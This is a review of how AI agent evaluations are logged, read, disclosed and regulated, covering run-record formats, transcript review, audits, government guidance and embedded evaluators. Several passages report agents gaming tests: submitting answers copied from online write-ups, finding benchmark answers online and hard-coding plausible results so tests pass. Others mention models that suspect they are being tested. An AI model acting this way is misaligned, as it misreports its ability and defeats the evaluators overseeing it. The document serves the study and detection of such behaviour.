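Masters and colleagues present this analysis as one the original work did not report. That is doubtful, since the title of the dataset's paper, Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP: Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety*, suggests otherwise. But nobody could have done the analysis from a log of written replies alone.

They also reanalysed runs by teams of agents, taken from the MAESTRO dataset. The median failed run used 78,523 tokens, almost seven times as many as the median successful run, which used 11,586. The higher token use did not necessarily cause the failures, since a hard task can lead to both.

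### A rollout card, part by part

A rollout card is the format that Masters and colleagues propose for publishing run records together with the scores calculated from them. For the 500 runs of SWE-agent with GPT-4o, a full card would contain:

1. **The record.** This holds all 500 runs, including the 50 without a repair. The software logs a crash as a change in the run's status, like any other event, so a crashed run stays in the record.
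2. **The view.** This is the part of the record that an analysis reads. A success rate needs only the task, the repair and the test result, while a safety analysis needs the tool calls.
3. **The reporting rule.** This turns the view into a number. The card gives the scoring script, its version and its settings. It could list one rule that divides the solved tasks by 500 and another that divides them by 450.
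4. **The drops manifest.** This lists what each score leaves out. For the second rule, it would name the 50 excluded runs and the filter that removed them. For both, it would note that the score ignores timing and tool calls.

Masters and colleagues built the format into their software, ERGON, which writes part of the manifest automatically. Scoring scripts read the record through a program that logs every field and row they use, so researchers don't have to list these from memory. They still have to explain in words what the score can no longer show, such as the order of events.

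On disk, a card is a folder with a summary file, five logs and, if necessary, a subfolder for large items. The summary file includes fingerprints of the contents, so readers can detect later changes. Software may add lines to the logs but not change old ones, so a correction appears as a new line and a deletion leaves a marker. If researchers withhold private or licensed material, they state on the card what they removed and why, and whether the rest is a full record, a redacted one or only a summary.

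Masters and colleagues released 21 collections as cards, 11 of which contain full multi-step runs. The GAP and MLE-bench collections contain labels or submissions instead of full runs, so two of the most striking results needed much less than a full record. This is encouraging for groups that can publish only part of their records. Masters and colleagues converted existing data for every test, so their tests don't show how well other groups would fill in cards for new runs, or how much work that would take.

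### Reading the records

Someone still has to read the records, which can take a long time. Anthropic found its three incidents of 2026 by searching stored transcripts, which are run records in readable form. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 runs on cybersecurity tasks, many of them with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. A person would need about 40 minutes to read 10,000 words, so reading 6,390 transcripts of that length would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

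Reading a sample of runs takes less work than reading them all but can miss rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in one run out of a hundred, a reviewer who reads 20 runs chosen at random has an 18% chance of seeing it, and would have to read about 300 for a 95% chance. CAISI (2025) recommends using language models to search transcripts for cheating and encourages evaluators to share information about their review methods when they report results.

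CAISI's tool fills in a template with the transcript, background on the task and examples of what to look for on that benchmark. Three judging models each review the completed template and give a score, and CAISI reports a detection when their average confidence is 5 or higher. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 used an online solution to solve a task and one in which o3 did. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up of the challenge and submitted the answer it contained. CAISI found no such cases for the nine other models.

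Kapoor and colleagues used a search tool called Docent on 2,184 transcripts from four of HAL's benchmarks. They started with simple questions, such as whether the agent had broken an instruction, and refined each one into detailed criteria for GPT-5 to apply. They found the leaked test examples in TAU-bench's official harness this way, after $1,000 had been spent on runs. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases where an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. On CORE-Bench, some agents had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

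The transcripts also let readers distinguish between failures that receive the same score. An agent that gives no answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero on a typical web benchmark. In HAL's flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes paid with the wrong card.

In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three of the benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Kapoor and colleagues can't tell whether the agent would otherwise have succeeded, so a reader can't be sure that these runs reveal little about the model and should be excluded. Checking would require restoring each run to the point of failure, fixing the fault and letting the agent continue.

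Kapoor and colleagues also had people check between 31 and 49 flagged runs for each of three questions. The reviewers agreed with 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags. They did not check the runs that Docent had not flagged, so the rate of missed cases is unknown. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) says that much current knowledge about such searches comes from informal experiments, and that it is an open question how far their reliability falls as transcripts get longer. Counts of cheating like CAISI's are therefore best read as minimums.

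Finding no flaws in the transcripts doesn't prove that a test is sound. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes access to the correct answers among the flaws that transcripts can reveal, but this flaw shows up only if an agent finds the answers. If they sit in a file that no agent opens, the transcripts will look clean until a later model opens it.

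### What a record cannot show

Readers can't tell from a record alone whether it is complete. In the benchmark used by Salman and colleagues, ten failed entries showed zero for start-up time, processor use, memory and the complexity of the agent's activity. The researchers treated these values as missing but kept the failures in the score. The zeros might mean that the agent never started or that the measuring software broke, which would be a reason to exclude the run. In the smaller set of 23 tasks, the records included a cause for only seven of 30 failures.

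Software that analyses records can't restore what the harness never logged. *Transect* (2026), for example, describes a tool for examining long runs that covers only the agent and sub-agent activity recoverable from the logs. A fingerprint can show that nobody has changed a file since publication, but not that the file included every run. An outside total, or a list of runs drawn up in advance, would be a better check for missing runs. If a provider billed for 50 million tokens and the published runs add up to 30 million under the same counting rules, the researchers should explain the other 20 million.

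A record also cannot settle why a model acted as it did. Many models write out their reasoning before acting, and reviewers use it to judge whether an agent meant to cheat or suspected a test, but this reasoning may leave out what drove the choice. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) presents a tool that checks whether a model's answer agrees with its written reasoning, and the tool's instructions rule out any claims about the model's internal processes. If the two disagree, the reasoning doesn't account for the answer, but even when they agree, the model may have reached the answer in some other way.

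Tool calls and their results are firmer evidence, as the 997 refusals in the GAP data suggest, because they record what the agent did rather than how it described itself. But they don't show why the agent did it. When GPT-5.5 writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, a reviewer can report the remark but can't tell from that run whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Testers would have to run the model again without the cues that made it suspicious.

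## What existing norms and laws ask for, and what gets reported

Researchers who test an agent can consult many documents on what to publish. Most of the older ones concern trained models and datasets, because research communities wrote them before agents were common. Governments have since added guidance and a few laws. Most of these documents contain little about harnesses and budgets, and two surveys from 2026 found that published results often omit these details.

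### Checklists for datasets, models and training

Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, describe a dataset, including who collected it, how, and why. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describe a trained model. That year, Joelle Pineau and colleagues brought a reproducibility checklist to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Authors use it mainly to report training details such as random seeds, hardware and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training begins).

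None of these would have explained the gap between the two GPT-5 mini scores. Both groups tested a model of that name on SWE-bench Verified, so the same model card and datasheet would apply to both scores. Training details would not help either, since OpenAI had finished training the model before anyone ran these tests. Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue more generally that a model card describes what a company trained but not how a tester queried it, that a datasheet leaves out the evaluation environment, and that the reproducibility checklist covers an agent run only in part.

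The NeurIPS checklist has grown since 2019, and the 2025 edition has 16 questions, none specifically about agents. Authors must say whether they have disclosed everything needed to reproduce their main results, which for an agent would include the harness, budget and evaluator. But the checklist's examples of experimental details are data splits, hyperparameters and optimisers, so an author who tested an agent might not think to disclose the harness. The question about language models covers only their use as an important, original or non-standard part of the research method.

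In its guidelines, NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on preliminary or failed attempts. In research on agents, this disclosure would usefully give readers some idea of how much work lay behind the published runs.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi take the spread of model cards, datasheets and checklists as a sign that researchers might adopt a new standard for agent runs. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, are less hopeful about forms filled in by hand, which they say duplicate work and have not been widely adopted. The two views are compatible because NeurIPS can reject a paper submitted without its checklist, but nobody has that power over a company's blog post.

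### Twelve benchmark papers

The audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, published in May 2026, covers eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced static ones, where a model answers each question once. They scored each paper in up to five fields, giving 0 for absent disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 1 for full, and averaged the scores. They did not weight the fields, to avoid an argument about which matters most.

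| Field | What Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for | Mean, agent papers | Mean, static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, tasks run, evaluator version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Name and version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, image digest | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, passes per task, run date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or running time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
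| Failures | Named categories, with counts, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

AgentBench, a collection of eight environments, scored highest of the agent papers, at 0.70. Its paper has a table showing how often runs in each environment ended because of an invalid action, an invalid format or reaching a limit. The SWE-bench paper scored 0.20, as did the paper on GAIA, a test for general assistants. SWE-bench's developers discussed failures, observing for instance that models tend to write primitive Python code, but they didn't count the failures, so the paper got no credit in that field.

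The harness field, which applies only to agent papers, raises the agent average from 0.36 to 0.38 in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures. They suggest that it lowers the average. Most of the gap comes from cost and benchmark identity.

Uneven marking explains part of the cost gap. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, received full marks because its paper reported the computing power and carbon emissions of training. The SWE-bench paper also reported training compute, 20 hours on four graphics processors, but scored zero because it omitted the cost of running models on the benchmark. If MBPP had also scored zero, the static average would be 0.59 instead of 0.66.

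The marks for inference settings have a similar problem. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both give the sampling method and the number of passes per task, but not the software that ran the open-weight models. Yet SWE-bench received half marks and AgentBench full marks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi at first disagreed on this decision.

Such decisions have little effect on the averages. Changing one mark by half a point moves the agent mean by just over 0.01, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three marks. The finding that no agent paper reported inference costs is a little less certain than the finding that none gave an image digest. The AgentBench paper gave approximate numbers of model calls, but no token counts or prices, and the full papers for OSWorld and MLE-bench may include costs that are missing from their abstracts and code repositories.

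The larger weakness is the sample. All eight agent papers first appeared in 2023 or 2024 and introduce benchmarks, whereas most scores people now compare come from later reports by other groups. The SWE-bench paper tested models without an agent harness, so its zero in the harness field could as easily have been "not applicable". Moghadasi and Ghaderi presume that a 2025 paper reporting a SWE-bench score would do better in that field. They recommend an audit of 50 to 100 papers with a second auditor.

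### Over a hundred thousand results

Reuel and colleagues covered far more results, including recent ones, but in much less depth. They combined a shared database of evaluation results with catalogues of models and automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks. The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. (The abstract gives 101,843 results and the main text 101,955.)

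They counted each combination of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method as one case, for a total of 50,461. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For most tests they required only two settings, the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agent tests they also required the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits, and the plan and limits were missing from every agent case.

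That last figure probably reflects how the database was compiled more than what evaluators disclose. McFadyen and colleagues, who checked their sources individually, found token budgets in almost a third of them, and the SWE-bench team publishes its step and cost limits. The database draws on scraped leaderboards, logs from test software and contributions from users, so it may have missed limits given in accompanying papers. Reuel and colleagues argue that the same gaps would appear on any platform that used these sources. That may be true of leaderboards that show only scores, but a tool that also drew on the papers would presumably fill some of the gaps.

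The 96.5% also depends on which settings a report must include to count as complete. A report could describe its harness, prompts and budget in full and still count as incomplete because it left out the temperature. Yet Epoch AI's experiments gave much stronger evidence that the harness affects scores than that the temperature does.

The median score for documentation of the benchmarks themselves was 10.7%, or three of 28 fields. Much of this documentation comes from the automatically generated descriptions, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the other two thirds could score poorly even if their papers were excellent. Two fields were blank for every benchmark, but one of them, which records whether a benchmark is still maintained, is a new field that developers fill in voluntarily.

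Comparing developers with outsiders is fairer, because the comparison uses 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported. Developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Part of this difference may also come from how the data was collected. Test software logs these settings automatically, and outsiders may be more likely to share the logs, whereas developers often publish their scores in an announcement. For example, OpenAI's list of the tasks it skipped on SWE-bench Verified is very useful to readers but would not count in this comparison.

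Independent checks were rare, with only one party reporting a result for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks. Where several organisations had used the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues made no allowance for chance, which could easily produce a five-point difference on a benchmark with 100 tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain all the large differences, but so many settings are unreported that readers often can't identify the other causes.

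Readers had only the developer's report for 15.1% of agent benchmark results, compared with 0.8% of safety benchmark results.

### Guidance from governments

The official guidance closest to the needs of agent testers is NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). NIST published it on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results, for both language models and agent systems. It is for technical staff at companies that develop, deploy or test these systems.

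The practices in NIST's January draft, AI 800-2, are voluntary, and NIST asked commenters which practices were established, emerging or missing. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with findings from research on the reliability of agents. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited the January draft.

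CAISI, the NIST centre that wrote the draft, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Its next draft on evaluation, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), covers a different kind of test, which measures "uplift", the help an AI system gives a person beyond what they could do without it. The draft was announced in November and is open for comment until 22 February.

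The International Network's July 2026 guidance formally excludes agent tests, so it refers evaluators to other documents for agent reliability, harness design and test environment configuration, including the NIST draft and an example protocol from METR. Evaluators who follow these references find a draft and documents from individual research groups.

Many of the Network's recommendations are still useful for agents. It asks evaluators to keep full logs, including the agent's exchanges with the environment and the judging model's output. They should record the model version, provider, exact code revision and settings, and label each log as coming from debugging, development or the final test. If a model's output mentions that it may be in a test, they should report this with the results.

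Some of the advice is harder to apply. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests tuning the setup on 70–80% of a benchmark's tasks and reporting results only on the rest, though it says the absolute number of tasks matters more. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where McFadyen and colleagues ran 86 tasks, that split would leave about 17 to 26 for the final score. The standard error could then reach 10 to 12 points, too large for most comparisons between models. Agent testers may need to tune on a separate benchmark instead.

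Canada's guidance deals more directly with publication. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the federal innovation and industry department (ISED), says evaluators should aim to be as transparent as possible, in proportion to the risk. At a minimum, they should publish the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest.

| Part of an agent result | International Network | Canada |
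|---|---|---|
| Environment | Keep a log of interactions; see other documents for its configuration | Describe the test data |
| Harness | Record prompts and the code revision; see other documents for harness design | Publish system prompts and other settings that could affect the result |
| Budget | Document reasoning effort and the number of trials | No specific request |
| Evaluator | Check judging models against people and keep their logs | Publish the scoring method, including a judging model's version and prompt |
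| Discarded settings | Record them, with reasons | No specific request |
| Conflicts of interest | No specific request | Disclose any relationship with the developer |

The two documents complement each other, but a programme could follow both and still not publish its token limit or the digest of its container image. ISED acknowledges that complex systems can require "quite a lot of detail" about the setup but does not list what that detail should include. A competent evaluator might supply it anyway, but two evaluators could report different details and both claim to have followed the guidance.

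ISED is more specific about uncertainty and calls for a confidence interval in almost every evaluation. Its example is a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The interval shows how the score might change with a different set of similar questions. Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks (CORE-Bench Hard has 45), so their intervals would be even wider.

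ISED also distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developer. Most laws on advanced AI similarly distinguish between disclosure to the public and disclosure to the regulator.

### What the laws require

Legislators have focused on severe risks, not on the accuracy of benchmark scores. Their rules apply mainly to companies that develop the most powerful models. A university group that publishes a coding score or a small company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually has no duties under these rules.

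The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers method in the most detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. As the International Network notes, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects what the test was meant to measure rather than a fault in the setup. External validity means the result also holds under real conditions. The appendix also says that, for elicitation, the harness and tools should match the way people are likely to use the model.

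California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires less detail. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. The summaries don't have to name the harness or give the budget.

| | What the regulator receives | What the public receives |
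|---|---|---|
| EU code | A detailed report on the model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | A summary, where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents | The company's framework, and summaries of its risk assessments for new models |

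The EU's random samples are valuable because the company can't show only its best runs. But five are too few to reveal rare behaviour, such as cheating in one run out of a hundred. The EU's AI Office, which receives the reports, can ask for more samples, but the public can't and has to trust the office to notice when more are needed.

New York came close to adopting a stronger rule. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to replicate the procedure, though it did not require them to publish that detail. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, which has no replication requirement.

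### Companies' reports on their models and agents

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a *system card*, a long document that accompanies a new model. In California, they can publish the required summaries in a system card, so the law adds little pressure to change the format. System cards tend to describe the model, but customers often use an agent with its own harness, tools and permissions.

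The *2025 AI Agent Index*, compiled by researchers at several universities, examined 30 released agents. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself. The index focuses on safety information, so a company could publish detailed capability scores and still do badly. But a buyer who wants to know how one of these agents behaves with access to email or company files would usually have to rely on tests of the underlying model, which may have used different tools and permissions.

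### Missing rules and rules not followed

Most of the omissions in the twelve benchmark papers broke no specific rule, because conferences did not require image digests, harness versions or counts of failed runs when those papers appeared. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no paper that misstated its methods, and they gave zeros only for omissions. None of the 50 projects that Masters and colleagues examined showed failed runs beside the headline score, so the software gave authors little help.

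In 2023, when NeurIPS accepted the paper on Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, it already asked authors about computing resources, but the audit found no inference costs in the paper. The rule was too weak to get them published, and the omission wasn't necessarily a breach, because authors could answer "no" and the question didn't mention the cost of running models on a benchmark.

Outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow the rules on risk assessments. Two signatories of the EU code could publish similar summaries of a few paragraphs, even if one gave the AI Office a thorough account of its harness and budget and the other gave it very little. In California, a vague summary may satisfy the law.

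Whoever controls publication can add a disclosure rule where none exists. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that a leaderboard could accept a file of settings with each score and show which fields were blank, without waiting for companies to agree on a standard. A longer checklist is unlikely to help when authors already leave questions unanswered. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect better results from harnesses that write out the settings automatically, and have published patches of about 30 lines each that do this for two open-source projects.

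## What may be withheld, and how a withheld result can still be checked

Authors leave some facts out by oversight and others on purpose. ISED lists three things that evaluators may have to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and test sets that could end up in training data. Companies would also want to withhold trade secrets, and anyone who publishes run records has to consider the privacy of people whose data appears in them.

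A laboratory is justified in withholding an item only if publishing it would do harm, the harm would outweigh what readers lose without it, and no partial release would avoid the harm. These conditions have to hold for each item separately, so a laboratory with good reason to withhold its tasks may have no reason to withhold its harness.

### Five grounds for withholding

The best-supported reason for withholding benchmark tasks is that public ones leak into training data. A model trained on a benchmark's tasks can score higher without being more capable, and OpenAI found signs of this in GPT-5.2's results on SWE-bench Verified. Withholding a few tasks isn't enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar practice material. ISED therefore argues that evaluators must withhold a large proportion, though evaluators disagree about how large. This reason no longer applies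 once the maintainers retire the benchmark. It is also weaker when a model runs on its developer's servers, because every test sends the private tasks to the developer.

Publishing some methods and results helps attackers. ISED compares publishing everything about a test of safeguards to giving the public a playbook for attacking the model. The harm depends on what attackers already know. A working exploit for an unpatched flaw could help them a great deal, while one that security researchers published years ago adds little. For dangerous datasets, ISED suggests publishing how the evaluators built and validated the data, with invented examples in place of real ones.

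Companies also treat their harnesses and training methods as commercial assets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives commercial sensitivity as one reason the company doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, with computing and training information as examples. A rival could quickly copy a good harness, and fear of this might lead a company to publish fewer results. But when a company chooses to advertise a score, readers can't interpret it without knowing roughly what the harness does. A description of the harness's behaviour would give readers most of what they need while helping rivals much less than the code would.

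Run records can contain customers' emails, passwords or copyrighted articles, and the people concerned have usually not agreed to publication. This is a strong reason to remove those passages, but it applies much less to tests such as TAU-bench, whose airline customers are invented.

Small groups may lack the staff and money for full reporting. If disclosure rules drove them out of the field, companies would be left to test their own agents, which would be worse for readers than a few gaps in the reports. These concerns can excuse a small group from producing new information, but they don't justify hiding information it already has.

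| Ground | What it can justify withholding | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks into training data | Most tasks and answers, and the parts of run records that reveal them | The number and type of tasks, how people checked them, the harness, the budget |
| Help to attackers | Working exploits, weapons questions with answers, prompts that defeat safeguards | The number of attempts and failures, the budget, the kind of attacker assumed |
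| Commercial value | Source code, training details, perhaps the exact system prompt | The harness's name and version, what it keeps from earlier steps, retries, the stopping rule |
| Personal or licensed material | The passages concerned | Model versions, token counts, how each run ended, the evaluator's verdicts |
| Burden on small groups | Extra runs, large human-marked samples, a cleaned public archive | Settings already in a configuration file, totals of runs and crashes |

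### Two hard cases

A laboratory that keeps its tasks private can still disclose its token budget without leaking them, because a limit of ten million tokens reveals nothing about any question. Commercial secrecy is a slightly better reason to withhold token use than the risk of leaks, since token counts for each task might help a rival estimate what an unreleased model costs to run. The laboratory could address that concern by publishing only the limit and the share of runs that reached it. In practice, a laboratory can easily disclose its methods while keeping its tasks private. Epoch AI, for example, publishes its prompt and code for FrontierMath but keeps nearly all of the problems private.

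In the second case, a laboratory finds that its model can carry out a dangerous attack and reports the success without saying how many runs failed. An attacker would learn little from the number of failures except how reliable the model is, but readers would learn a great deal, because one success in 200 runs calls for different precautions than 150 successes.

The number of crashed runs matters even more when the laboratory reports that its model can't do something dangerous. If all 200 runs fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1.5%. If 150 of them failed only because the test machine crashed, just 50 runs are informative, and the upper limit rises to about 5.8%. A laboratory that hid the crashes would make its model look safer than the evidence supports.

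A laboratory may legitimately withhold information in two cases. A detailed account of why each attempt failed could show an attacker which step to fix, so the laboratory might publish only broad categories of failure. If a method still defeats the safeguards of a model on sale to the public, the laboratory may reasonably delay publishing the whole result until it has repaired the safeguards.

### Redacted records and public samples

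Masters and colleagues distinguish five ways to release a run record: in full, with passages redacted, "gated" for approved readers only, as a derived view such as a table of outcomes, or as a description without the data. Readers of a redacted record can still count the runs and add up the tokens. They can re-score the work only if the record still includes the material the evaluator used, and they can't tell whether a missing passage showed the agent cheating.

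A gated record lets approved readers check both, and everyone else relies on what those readers report. ISED adds that developers may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it. A public report can state who holds the fuller version, so readers know whom to ask.

Publishing a small sample of tasks lets readers judge whether the tasks are clear and whether the evaluator marks them fairly. A random sample is much more informative than one the owner chooses. Epoch AI eventually found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. A random sample of 12 problems from a set with that error rate would include at least one faulty problem more than 99% of the time, whereas 12 problems picked as good examples might include none.

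Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on the public and private tasks, as ISED suggests. A much higher score on the public tasks is a sign that the model has trained on them. The comparison works only if both groups are equally difficult, which is easiest to arrange by splitting the tasks at random before publishing any.

### Commitments made before a run

A programme can prove that it fixed its tasks or plan in advance without revealing them, using a *cryptographic commitment*. It relies on the same kind of fingerprint that identifies a container image:

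1. Before the runs, the programme writes a file *m*, which might hold the task list, the budget and the rules for excluding runs. It also generates a long random number *r*.
2. It computes the fingerprint *c* = SHA-256(*r*, *m*) and publishes *c* somewhere that records the date.
3. After the runs, it reveals *r* and *m*, either to everyone or to an auditor, who computes the fingerprint again and compares it with *c*.

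The fingerprint stops the programme from swapping in a different file later, and the random number keeps the contents secret. Without the random number, a reader who knew that the file held only a token limit could compute the fingerprint of every plausible limit until one matched.

A programme with 500 private tasks can commit to all of them at once and still reveal them one at a time. It fingerprints each task together with a separate random number, then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one fingerprint is left to publish. To show that a task was in the set, it reveals the task, its random number and about nine other fingerprints, since nine rounds of pairing are enough for 512 tasks. An outsider could pick 30 tasks at random and ask to see them. If a tenth of all the tasks were faulty, the 30 would include at least one faulty task about 96% of the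 time. The programme would have to replace those 30 tasks if they became public.

The method takes almost no effort, but it proves only that a file existed on a certain date and has not changed since. It doesn't prove that the agent worked on those tasks, that nobody had leaked them, or that the programme reported every run. As with registered plans, a laboratory could make several commitments and reveal only one, so readers need to ask about any it has not revealed.

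### Sequestered test data

An outside body can also hold the tasks and run the tests itself. NIST began such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. NIST (2026) describes it as a "sequestered testbed environment", meaning that the test data stays on machines that NIST controls. Developers volunteer their models and must sign an agreement to take part, and NIST supplies the data, metrics and scoring. NIST says this arrangement will keep the evaluation data out of training.

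A reader of an AITE result would know that the developer had not chosen the tasks, marked the answers or practised on the questions. The reader would still have to trust NIST that the tasks were sound. A voluntary programme also provides no information about models whose developers do not take part.

AITE doesn't yet test agents. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, its first three tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, using models that take both images and text. Agents would be harder to test this way because NIST would have to host whole environments, accept outside harnesses, and prevent the agent from sending tasks out over the network. If the model ran on its developer's servers, the first prompt would send the task outside the testbed.

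### Embedded evaluators after the September pledges

A company that can't publish its evidence can let outsiders inspect it. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to bringing independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. By late November, both companies had signed agreements, but on quite different terms.

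Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

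OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involved METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are clearest for Apollo and Transluce, which both published them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and staff | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts |
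| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can still disclose | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether they mattered | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

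Anthropic has come closer to its pledge. METR has the access it was promised, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. OpenAI has not yet matched this access. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), a scope that OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed.

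Critics have focused on assessors' limited access to OpenAI's staff and their conversations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointing out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, though it can ask for others. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

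Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, according to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the programme but considers it a retreat from Altman's promise.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what assessors examine. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) The criticism of the access is fair, but an assessor with restricted access can still find real faults, provided it says what it could not see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an assessor's right to describe the limits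 of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic is the first real test of how much readers gain from a redacted assessment. METR says Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, whereas CNA had reported that it could require only "narrowly defined" redactions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can tell which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. They can't weigh that evidence themselves, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

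Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Faster rivals would harm Anthropic commercially and, if rapid progress is dangerous, would also put the public at risk. The redactions protect against both, so an outsider can't tell how much each reason contributed.

Redactions don't have to be heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is very useful to readers deciding how far to trust a report with gaps.

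An inspection is easiest to interpret when it tests a specific claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute the developer's own safety claims. Apollo will examine four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert human control during internal use. The same approach would suit a benchmark score. An evaluator inside the company could check the published number of runs against the company's logs and re-score a random sample of those runs, which would require far less access than studying the whole training process.

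### Who owns the benchmark, and who has seen it

FrontierMath shows how private access can create a conflict of interest. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its model o3. In January 2025, Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. It had not consistently told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the partnership, and it said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

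Epoch AI also clarified that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set of 50. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement, and the later comparison of seen and unseen problems makes a large advantage unlikely. But readers of the o3 announcement couldn't consider whether OpenAI had an advantage, because they didn't know about the arrangement.

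None of the five grounds for withholding justified keeping the funding secret. Keeping the problems secret protected the test, but disclosing the funding would only have exposed the two organisations to questions. Anyone who reports a score on a private benchmark should name its owner and funder, list who has seen the problems and who has seen the answers, and disclose any agreement about training on them. If testers sent the problems to a company's servers, they should also say whether the company could keep them.

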